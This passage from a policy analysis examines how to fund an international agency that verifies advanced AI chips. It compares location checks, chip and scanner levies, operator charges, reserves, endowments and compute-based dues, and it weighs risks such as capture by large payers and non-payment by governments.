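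An early version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists several acceptable methods. Auditors could visit the buyer's data centre and count the chips, or an American company that kept secure control of the chips could certify that they were all there. The chip could also answer a signal from a trusted server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because ordinary network traffic can delay it.

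The Congressional Budget Office expects the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses chip exports, to need ten more employees at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Taxpayers would pay for them because the bureau cannot charge for licence applications. The estimated $600 million in duty from one quarter's sales is 50 times that cost.

The cost to industry is largely unknown. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill's private-sector mandate to cost less than $214 million a year, but that estimate covers only companies that do not need a licence and would have to answer requests for information. It leaves out the security measures required for a licence, which include the expensive parts of the bill, such as audits and new software. Licence conditions do not legally count as mandates because nobody is entitled to an export licence.

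Chip makers would pay for the location software, and data-centre owners would provide staff time for audits. Both would try to pass the cost on to customers. If software and servers cost a chip maker an assumed $50 million a year and it sold five million chips a year, the cost would be $10 per chip. A $50,000 audit would add $50 per chip at a site with 1,000 chips and $2,500 per chip at a site with 20. Location software would therefore suit small sites better than audits.

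Supporters of the bill expect large benefits. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024, and it describes location checks as proven technology that needs no hardware changes. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that the checks could give attackers a new way into the systems that run on these chips. If so, data-centre owners would also have to pay to defend against those attacks.

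Congress has not settled how much to require. One amendment (House Rules Committee, 2025) would have made location checks compulsory for exported chips within a year. Under another, dated 28 June 2026 (House Rules Committee, 2026), officials would study possible measures, estimate their cost and recommend cost-effective ones.

When chip makers pay for checks, the government earns nothing from approving more exports, so it lacks the incentive that critics see in the 25% duty. But a company that pays for its own checks has a reason to choose cheap ones and ignore small discrepancies. The committee's Republicans say Teter indicated that, in 2025, he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips, which are newer and more powerful than the H200, as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips is about three times the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100s.

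## Designing a levy on advanced chips or scanners

A charge of about $17 on every $30,000 chip would raise the $200 million a year assumed for the verification agency, and buyers would barely notice it. But revenue would fall if chip sales collapsed, even though the chips already sold would still need inspecting. Almost all the money would also come from a few companies in a few countries.

### Proposals that come close

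No direct proposal for an international levy on chips or scanners to pay for verification has been found. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* comes closest, arguing that the industry whose work creates a need for oversight should help pay for it. It cites as a precedent the fees that American tobacco companies pay towards their own regulation. Congress gave NIST, the US standards agency, at least $55 million for AI research in 2026, and the paper warns that such yearly grants depend on politics. But the paper is about national taxes, and it notes that the money need not go to oversight unless the law reserves it for that purpose.

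*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes two taxes on hardware. Data-centre operators would pay one on computer equipment, and importers or exporters would pay the other on AI chips. All 34 taxes are options for American local, state or federal governments. *The Case for Taxing AI*, an essay by Kritik Bakış, considers taxing energy, chips or computing time and lists AI safety research among many possible uses of the money.

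Other plans would spend the proceeds elsewhere. A bill in Congress would tax AI tokens and spend the money on housing, infrastructure, and care for children and the elderly (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Laurence Tubiana, an architect of the Paris Agreement, wants to tax AI and cryptocurrencies to pay for climate action (Rinnovabili, *Taxing AI and crypto could fund climate action, says Paris Agreement architect*).

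The closest international scheme is voluntary. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggests that large technology platforms donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions to a fund that would help poorer countries use AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has set a target of $3 billion for the fund, according to Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). If chip sellers donated 0.05% of an assumed $350 billion in yearly sales to a verification agency, it would receive $175 million, most of its budget, but the sellers could stop donating at any time.

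The UN paper also describes a compulsory charge that already works, a small addition to airline ticket prices. It has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year, for Unitaid, a global health body. Governments that agreed to the charge collect it at home and hand over the money. A chip levy would need the same cooperation, but from governments with much more at stake.

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) reviews the budgets of 20 international bodies and estimates that an agency enforcing AI standards would cost $50 million to $500 million a year, a range that includes the assumed $200 million. It proposes compulsory dues, supplemented by fees for auditing AI companies. In its example, 45 companies pay about $200,000 each, which raises $9 million, or less than 5% of the assumed budget.

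### Four places to collect

A government could collect the levy from the company that makes the scanners, the factory that makes the chips, the company that sells the chips, or the operator that installs them.

| Collection point | Number of payers | Ease of audit | Who probably bears the cost | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner maker | One for EUV machines | Very easy | Buyers of all advanced chips, including phone chips | Scanners already installed and those made outside the agreement |
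| Chip factory | A handful | Fairly easy where inspectors already count chips | Chip sellers and their customers | Factories outside the agreement |
| Chip seller | A few large ones | Easy for total sales, harder for individual products | Chip sellers and data-centre operators | Chips that companies design for their own use |
| Data-centre operator | Possibly thousands | Hard | Operators and users of AI | Hidden and smuggled chips |

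ASML sells so few EUV machines, at such high prices, that an auditor could check every sale. But the same machines print processors for phones and laptops. If advanced AI chips took up, say, 20% of the machines' time, a levy on the machines would put up to 80% of the cost of checking AI on users of other products.

A levy charged at the chip factory could use the counts that inspectors need anyway. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory they use. Inspectors could therefore check the number of chips against the number of memory stacks. An H200 carries six stacks. If every chip used six and the memory makers shipped 60 million stacks in a year, there should be about 10 million finished chips. If the factory declared only 8 million, 12 million stacks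 would be unaccounted for.

The factory's prices would be a poor base for the levy, however, because most of a chip's value is added later. Nvidia's latest gross margin was 74.8%, so its products cost about 25 cents to make per dollar of sales. At that ratio, $350 billion of chip sales would involve about $88 billion of production costs, and TSMC would receive only part of that. A fixed charge per working chip, adjusted for performance, would avoid disputes over price. Assuming annual output equal to 10 million H100s, the charge would be $20 per H100-equivalent.

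A levy on sellers could start from their published accounts, but the sales figures in them mix chips with other products. Nvidia, for example, sells complete racks that include processors, memory and networking equipment. If a $3 million rack contained $2 million of taxable chips, Nvidia could cut the chips' listed price to $1.5 million, raise the price of everything else and avoid a quarter of the levy. Google and Amazon mostly put the AI chips they design in their own data centres, so there may be no sale to tax, but a charge at the factory would cover those chips.

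Operators are the hardest to bill. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. The researchers attributed another 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller known companies and unknown owners. The tax office would not know whom to bill for hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions. The researchers had matched only 15% of all chips to particular sites, though they were looking only for large sites.

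Charging operators for the computing they do, instead of the chips they own, would require on-chip meters, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers unready. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing tokens where companies sell them, which would not require a meter on every chip. A token tax might help replace lost income tax, but it suits verification badly because a company training a new model sells no tokens from it until the training ends, and many agreements would restrict training most tightly.

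Smuggling affects the four points differently. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. Most smuggled chips are first sold legally, so a levy at the factory or on the first sale would already have been paid. An operator charge would miss these chips, but at a rate of 0.057% the lost revenue would be only about $570,000 per $1 billion of chips, which matters far less than not knowing where the chips are.

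### Charging once and finding who pays

If each of the four paid, the same chip would be levied several times. Suppose a factory charges $7,500 for a chip and its memory, the chip company sells it for $30,000, and a server builder resells it for $33,000. A 0.057% levy on every sale would total about $40, compared with $17 if it applied only to the chip company's sale. A company that did all three jobs itself would pay only on the last sale, so the levy would favour large integrated firms.

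Cato Institute (2026) objects to taxes on AI hardware because other businesses use AI to make their own products, so the cost builds up through the supply chain and depends on the number of steps. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, calls such a tax "about as bad as a tax can be" by the usual standards of public finance.

Both arguments are sound against a large tax meant to fund general spending, but weak against one this small. In the standard model, the economic loss from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, so a 0.057% levy would cause about 190,000 times less loss than a 25% tax on the same sales. Albrecht also accepts that a compute tax may make sense to someone who simply wants less AI. A slightly higher price would hardly undermine an agreement that already limits chips.

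The register of chips could prevent double charging. Inspectors would record each chip's serial number when the factory or first seller paid, and nobody would owe anything on later sales. Governments would also have to choose between taxing scanners and chips, or accept that factories would pass on part of the scanner levy to customers already paying the chip levy.

The company that pays the levy may not bear its full cost. In a textbook market with one seller, a constant cost of *c* per chip and a straight-line demand curve where demand reaches zero at price *a*, the most profitable price is (*a* + *c*) ÷ 2. A levy of *t* per chip raises the seller's cost to *c* + *t*, so the price rises by *t* ÷ 2. Buyers would pay about $8.50 of a $17 levy and the seller would absorb the rest.

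If a treaty capped chip production below demand, the seller would probably absorb the whole levy, because the number of chips would be fixed and the price would already be as high as buyers would pay for that number. Nvidia could afford the levy. Its latest quarterly profit was $65.3 billion, and at that rate it earns $200 million in less than seven hours.

### The rate for $200 million and $1 billion

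The rate is the agency's budget divided by taxable sales:

$200 million ÷ $350 billion = 0.057%

Nvidia's results suggest that $350 billion is a reasonable starting point. Its data-centre sales were $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Because sales were growing quickly, the total for the four quarters ending then must have been less than four times that figure, or $430 billion. The reported growth rates imply sales of about $89 billion one quarter earlier and $51 billion a year earlier. If sales rose every quarter, the four-quarter total was between about $299 billion and $374 billion.

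These sales include networking equipment and ordinary processors, which a levy might exempt, so they may overstate the levy's base. They also leave out chips sold by Nvidia's competitors and chips that cloud companies design for themselves, which makes the estimate too low. It is impossible to tell which error is larger without an agreed definition of an advanced chip.

A levy on scanners would need a rate of 0.69% to fund a $200 million budget if ASML sold €25 billion of machines a year, or $29 billion at the exchange rate of $1.16 per euro used earlier. If its sales were only €20 billion, the rate would be 0.86%.

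| Taxable sales | Amount per year | Rate for $200 million | Rate for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips (assumed) | $350 billion | 0.057% | 0.29% |
| Nvidia's data-centre sales at the latest pace | $430 billion | 0.046% | 0.23% |
| What sellers spend to make the chips (estimated) | $88 billion | 0.23% | 1.13% |
| ASML's machines (assumed) | $29 billion | 0.69% | 3.4% |

With a $1 billion budget, the levy on a $30,000 chip would be $86, still a small fraction of the $7,500 that the United States charges on an H200 bound for China. On a scanner with an assumed price of $230 million, the levy would be about $1.6 million for the smaller budget and $7.9 million for the larger one. Even the larger levy would be unlikely to deter a chip maker from buying the scanner, because no other company sells one.

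### When sales fall or stop

A fixed rate of 0.057% raises enough money only while sales stay near $350 billion.

| Situation | Taxable sales | Income at 0.057% | Rate needed for $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady sales | $350 billion | $200 million | 0.057% |
| Sales fall by 40% | $210 billion | $120 million | 0.095% |
| Treaty halts production | None | None | No rate would be enough |

The 40% fall is easy to deal with if the rate can change. Raising the rate to 0.095% would add about $11 to the levy on an H200. The oil pollution fund resets its rate this way each year. Billing companies for a past year's sales, as the fund does with oil, would give a compute agency time to adjust.

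The levy rate also needs to change when sales grow. Nvidia's data-centre sales rose by 110% in a year. At a fixed rate, an agency that began with $200 million would have had $420 million a year later, whether or not it had found enough good inspectors to hire. If it came to depend on the larger sum, the next fall in sales would be harder to absorb.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider a halt in chip production feasible because so few factories and suppliers would have to stop, and they treat it as a last resort for when inspectors cannot track production. During a halt, the agency would get nothing from new sales but would still have to monitor the world's 20.2 million existing chips. If owners retired 10% of the remaining chips each year, about 73% would be left after three years. Those chips would also be harder to replace, so their owners would have a stronger reason to hide them.

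Billing companies for the previous year's sales would provide at most one more year of income, and only if the companies agreed to pay for a business that the treaty had just stopped. A reserve would be safer, and it would need $400 million to cover two years without income. The agency could save that much in two years by charging twice the normal rate, or about $34 on an H200. If it waited until sales were falling, the higher rate would raise less and the companies would resist it more.

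A larger fund could replace the levy. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2012) recommended a €2 billion endowment for the IAEA, funded entirely by private contributions. For compute verification, a $5 billion endowment would produce $200 million a year at an assumed return of 4% after inflation. An extra levy of 0.29% would raise the $5 billion in five years if sales stayed at $350 billion. After that, the agency's main income would no longer depend on chip sales and would continue even if production halted.

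A fall in financial markets could reduce an endowment's income, and its managers would have to avoid shares in chip and AI companies, or the agency would profit when those companies did well. Governments may also dislike paying in advance for a body whose budget they could no longer cut. But the sum is only 1.4% of one year's assumed chip sales.

### Charging for machines already in use

A yearly charge on installed scanners would continue through a halt in production. Assuming factories have 300 EUV scanners, the charge per scanner would be about $667,000 for the $200 million budget or $3.3 million for the $1 billion budget. The smaller charge is about 0.3% of the assumed price of a new scanner. Inspectors could easily count the scanners because they are enormous and factories rarely move them.

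The charge would be steadier than a levy on ASML's new sales, which depend on when a few chip makers decide to expand. It would also be more concentrated. If TSMC owned half of the scanners, also an assumption, it would owe $100 million a year. Some of its machines make no AI chips, so it would have a good case for a discount, and every discount would raise the bill for the other owners.

China would pay almost nothing under a levy on EUV scanners, because export controls have kept ASML's EUV machines out of the country and its factories make AI chips with older scanners. Other governments would probably not accept a charge that largely exempted one of the two countries whose AI programmes matter most. Including older scanners would fix this, but many of them print chips for cars and household appliances. The agency would then have to check what each machine was making, and the levy would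 lose much of the simplicity of counting scanners.

During a halt, a factory could argue that it should not pay for an idle scanner, but the agency would still need to make sure that nobody restarted it. The charge should therefore end only when inspectors have seen the owner dismantle the scanner or permanently disable it. This would also give owners a small incentive to get rid of scanners they no longer use.

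Another option is to charge the levy on installed chips every year. Raising $200 million a year from 20.2 million chips would take $9.90 per chip, or $12.70 if the agency could collect only on the 15.7 million chips that Epoch AI traced to particular companies. This base matches the inspectors' work most closely, because a chip needs checking every year and not only when someone buys it. The agency would also collect more money when it found hidden chips, which would give it a financial reason to look for them, but it would lose money whenever it ordered an owner to destroy chips.

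The smallest owners would hardly be worth billing. A cluster of 17 H100s, just above the MIRI draft's threshold, would owe $168 a year, and collecting it from a foreign university could cost more than that. The treaty could exempt small clusters from the charge but still require inspections. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives for small owners that move their chips into large data centres, so that fewer operators have to take part. Waiving an annual charge of $9.90 per chip would not persuade many of them to move, so governments would need to offer more.

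### Who could hold back the money

Even a levy charged on millions of chips could draw most of its income from one company. If Nvidia had an assumed 80% of taxable sales, it would pay $160 million of the $200 million. If American companies together had 90%, and the US government collected the levy from them, $180 million would pass through Washington. In dues, the US would pay $50 million on the IAEA's scale or $100 million under the MIRI draft's even split. A levy on sellers would therefore give the US government more control over the agency's money than either system of dues, even if it looked like a tax on industry.

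If the levy were collected from ASML, all the money would come through the Netherlands. That may be safer, since the inspectors' most important findings would usually concern other countries. But the United States has pressed the Dutch government to restrict scanner exports, and it could also press it to pay late. If the levy were collected from chip factories, most of the money would come from Taiwan, which China would not want treated as a member state. Operators are spread across more countries, but many of the largest are American.

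Curl expects that, because chip technology is concentrated in a few countries, those countries will be reluctant to give an international body much control. Their cooperation would be easy to organise, but they could withdraw it just as easily.

Sales-based funding also gives the agency a stake in chip sales. With a 0.057% levy, rejecting a $20 billion order would cost the agency $11.4 million, nearly 6% of its budget. Even if managers never mentioned the money, they might find it easier to approve the order with conditions than to reject it. The carbon-credit regulator, which was funded by a fee on every credit, showed that such a body can act against its financial interest but may also start promoting the product it is supposed to check.

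States can remove most of this incentive by setting the budget first and then calculating the rate. The agency would get $200 million whether companies sold $300 billion of chips or $400 billion, and refusing an order would only raise the rate slightly for everyone. A fixed formula would also avoid the kind of bargaining with industry that shapes the FDA's fees. The formula would fail only if sales approached zero, and the agency would then need its reserve.

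Pooling the money would stop a company from directly paying the inspectors who visit its own sites. In Gujarat, a central pool was part of a set of reforms that made auditors more honest. A pool offers much less protection when one company supplies 80% of it, because everyone at the agency knows where most of the money comes from.

A limit on each payer's share would barely work for a chip levy. Capping Nvidia at 20% of the budget would reduce its payment to $40 million, but its much smaller competitors would have to pay $160 million instead of $40 million. One of the oil pollution funds did once have a similar cap on compulsory payments, and Curl cites a proposal by the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas to cap how much of a programme's voluntary funding can come from one donor.

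Companies would find it harder to withhold the levy if they had to pay it before their chips could leave the factory. Inspectors would add a chip to the register only after payment, and data centres could install only registered chips. Nvidia could then cut the agency's income only by stopping its own sales. A government could still tell its companies to ship without paying, but other members would see this breach of the agreement at once.

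A three-year budget would keep a payer from demanding cuts immediately after an unwelcome report. It would not guarantee payment on time, because members can approve a budget and then pay late, as some IAEA members have. The agency could ask for the money several months in advance and keep it in an account that no single government controlled. A payer that objected to a finding in June would then already have paid for December's inspections.

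Payers should not choose which inspectors visit their sites, either. A lottery could assign qualified inspectors at little cost under any funding method. States would still want some say over who entered sensitive sites, and IAEA members can object to particular inspectors. A compute treaty could allow each government a few objections a year, enough to refuse someone it suspected of spying but not to keep rejecting inspectors until it got a lenient one.

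These rules protect the agency quite well against companies, but in a dispute with a large government, only its cash reserves would let it keep paying its staff.

### Producers and governments outside the scheme

Some countries would make chips without joining the agreement. If they produced 20% of the world's advanced chips by value, the taxable base would shrink from $350 billion to $280 billion, and the rate would have to rise from 0.057% to 0.071% to raise the same revenue. Members would pay about $21 on each $30,000 chip instead of $17. The non-members would be free-riding, but the extra $4 per chip would not drive anyone out of business.

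Members could charge the same levy on chips imported from non-members, which would remove those chips' price advantage in members' markets. They could not tax chips that a non-member made and used at home. Those chips would also escape inspection, which would damage the agreement far more than the lost revenue.

Countries would have a stronger incentive to join if access to chips depended on payment as well as on the safeguards that Belfield proposes. This would put heavy pressure on a country that imports all its chips. It would put some pressure on a country that makes chips with foreign scanners, because the scanners need spare parts and expert maintenance. A country with its own scanners, factories and chip designers would have much less to lose.

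Members can free-ride too, by signing the agreement and then failing to collect the levy. If the levy applied to export sales, the US Constitution's ban on export taxes would give an American government an excuse not to collect it. The *BIS License Fee Prohibition Act* (2025), a draft House bill, would also stop officials from collecting any fee connected with an export licence and require them to refund what companies had already paid. The bill is aimed at the Trump administration's deal with Nvidia and AMD, but its wording is so broad that it could also prohibit a levy that funded inspectors.

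If the United States did not collect the levy, and its companies had 90% of sales, the rate for other sellers would have to rise from 0.057% to 0.57%. Members could avoid relying on Washington by charging TSMC's factory in Taiwan. TSMC would raise its prices, and Nvidia would bear part of the cost without any American law. Washington could still retaliate, as it threatened to do over the shipping charge. Chips made in the United States would escape the levy unless Congress agreed to tax them.

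The treaty could instead make each government responsible for the full amount, whether or not it collected anything from companies. The levy would then be a form of assessed dues based on chips. A country whose constitution forbids one kind of levy could pay from another tax or its general budget. The smaller of the two oil funds already bills governments for some shortfalls.

### Dues based partly on compute

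Dues could be based on the amount of compute in each country instead of its chip sales. Curl argues that dues should reflect what members get from an organisation, and notes that the IMO uses fleet size and the World Trade Organization uses trade. Compute is a reasonable equivalent because countries with more chips need more inspection. But if dues depended on compute alone, rich countries with few data centres would pay very little for protection they also want.

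A mixed formula would give the two measures equal weight:

State's share = ½ × share on the UN income scale + ½ × share of advanced compute

Suppose the United States has 25% on the income scale, as it does at the IAEA, and an assumed 60% of the world's advanced compute. Its share would be half of 25% plus half of 60%, or 42.5%, which is $85 million of a $200 million budget. The other figures in the table are also assumptions, except China's 20% on the income scale, which is close to its present share of IAEA dues.

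| | Income scale | Advanced compute | Mixed share | Dues under the mixed formula | Dues on income alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 60% | 42.5% | $85 million | $50 million |
| China | 20% | 15% | 17.5% | $35 million | $40 million |
| All other members | 55% | 25% | 40% | $80 million | $110 million |

American negotiators would probably prefer the income scale, which would save their government $35 million. They might accept the mixed formula as an improvement on the MIRI draft's even split with China, under which the United States would owe $100 million. But China would save $65 million compared with that split, so the agreement could stall over which country was getting the better deal, even though both sums are small for either government.

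Any charge based on compute gives countries a reason to under-report, but they would save very little by it. If the United States had 60% of the 20.2 million known chips and hid 202,000 of them, its dues would fall by about $400,000, or $2 per hidden chip. A small country would save just under $5 per hidden chip. A government would therefore have little reason to hide chips to lower its dues, though it might hide them to train a forbidden model.

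Negotiators would find it hard to decide which country a chip belongs to. An American company might own a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to a Japanese customer. Counting chips by location would match the inspectors' register, but it would charge Malaysia, which might only be hosting the data centre. Counting by ownership would charge the United States, but owners could set up subsidiaries elsewhere, much as shipowners choose which country's flag to sail under. Location is easier to verify, and a host government could recover the money from the data centre through an operator fee.

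Under the mixed formula, members would still divide the same $200 million if chip sales fell or even if production halted, because each state's dues would depend on income and existing chips. Each member could raise the money for its share through a chip levy, an operator fee or ordinary taxes, and the agency would not have to audit any company's sales.

It would not make anyone pay. The American share would be larger than on the IAEA's scale, so American arrears would do more damage. If the United States paid only 20% of its $85 million, the share of its OPCW dues it had paid by October 2026, the agency would be $68 million short, or 34% of its budget. The gap would be $40 million on the IAEA's scale.

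Interest on late dues and an earlier loss of voting rights would give countries less reason to withhold dues, but neither would help the agency meet its payroll. Congress would still have to approve the American payment each year. The agency would need a reserve of $170 million to cover two years without American payments. A chip levy of 0.049% could raise that amount in one year, before any dispute began.
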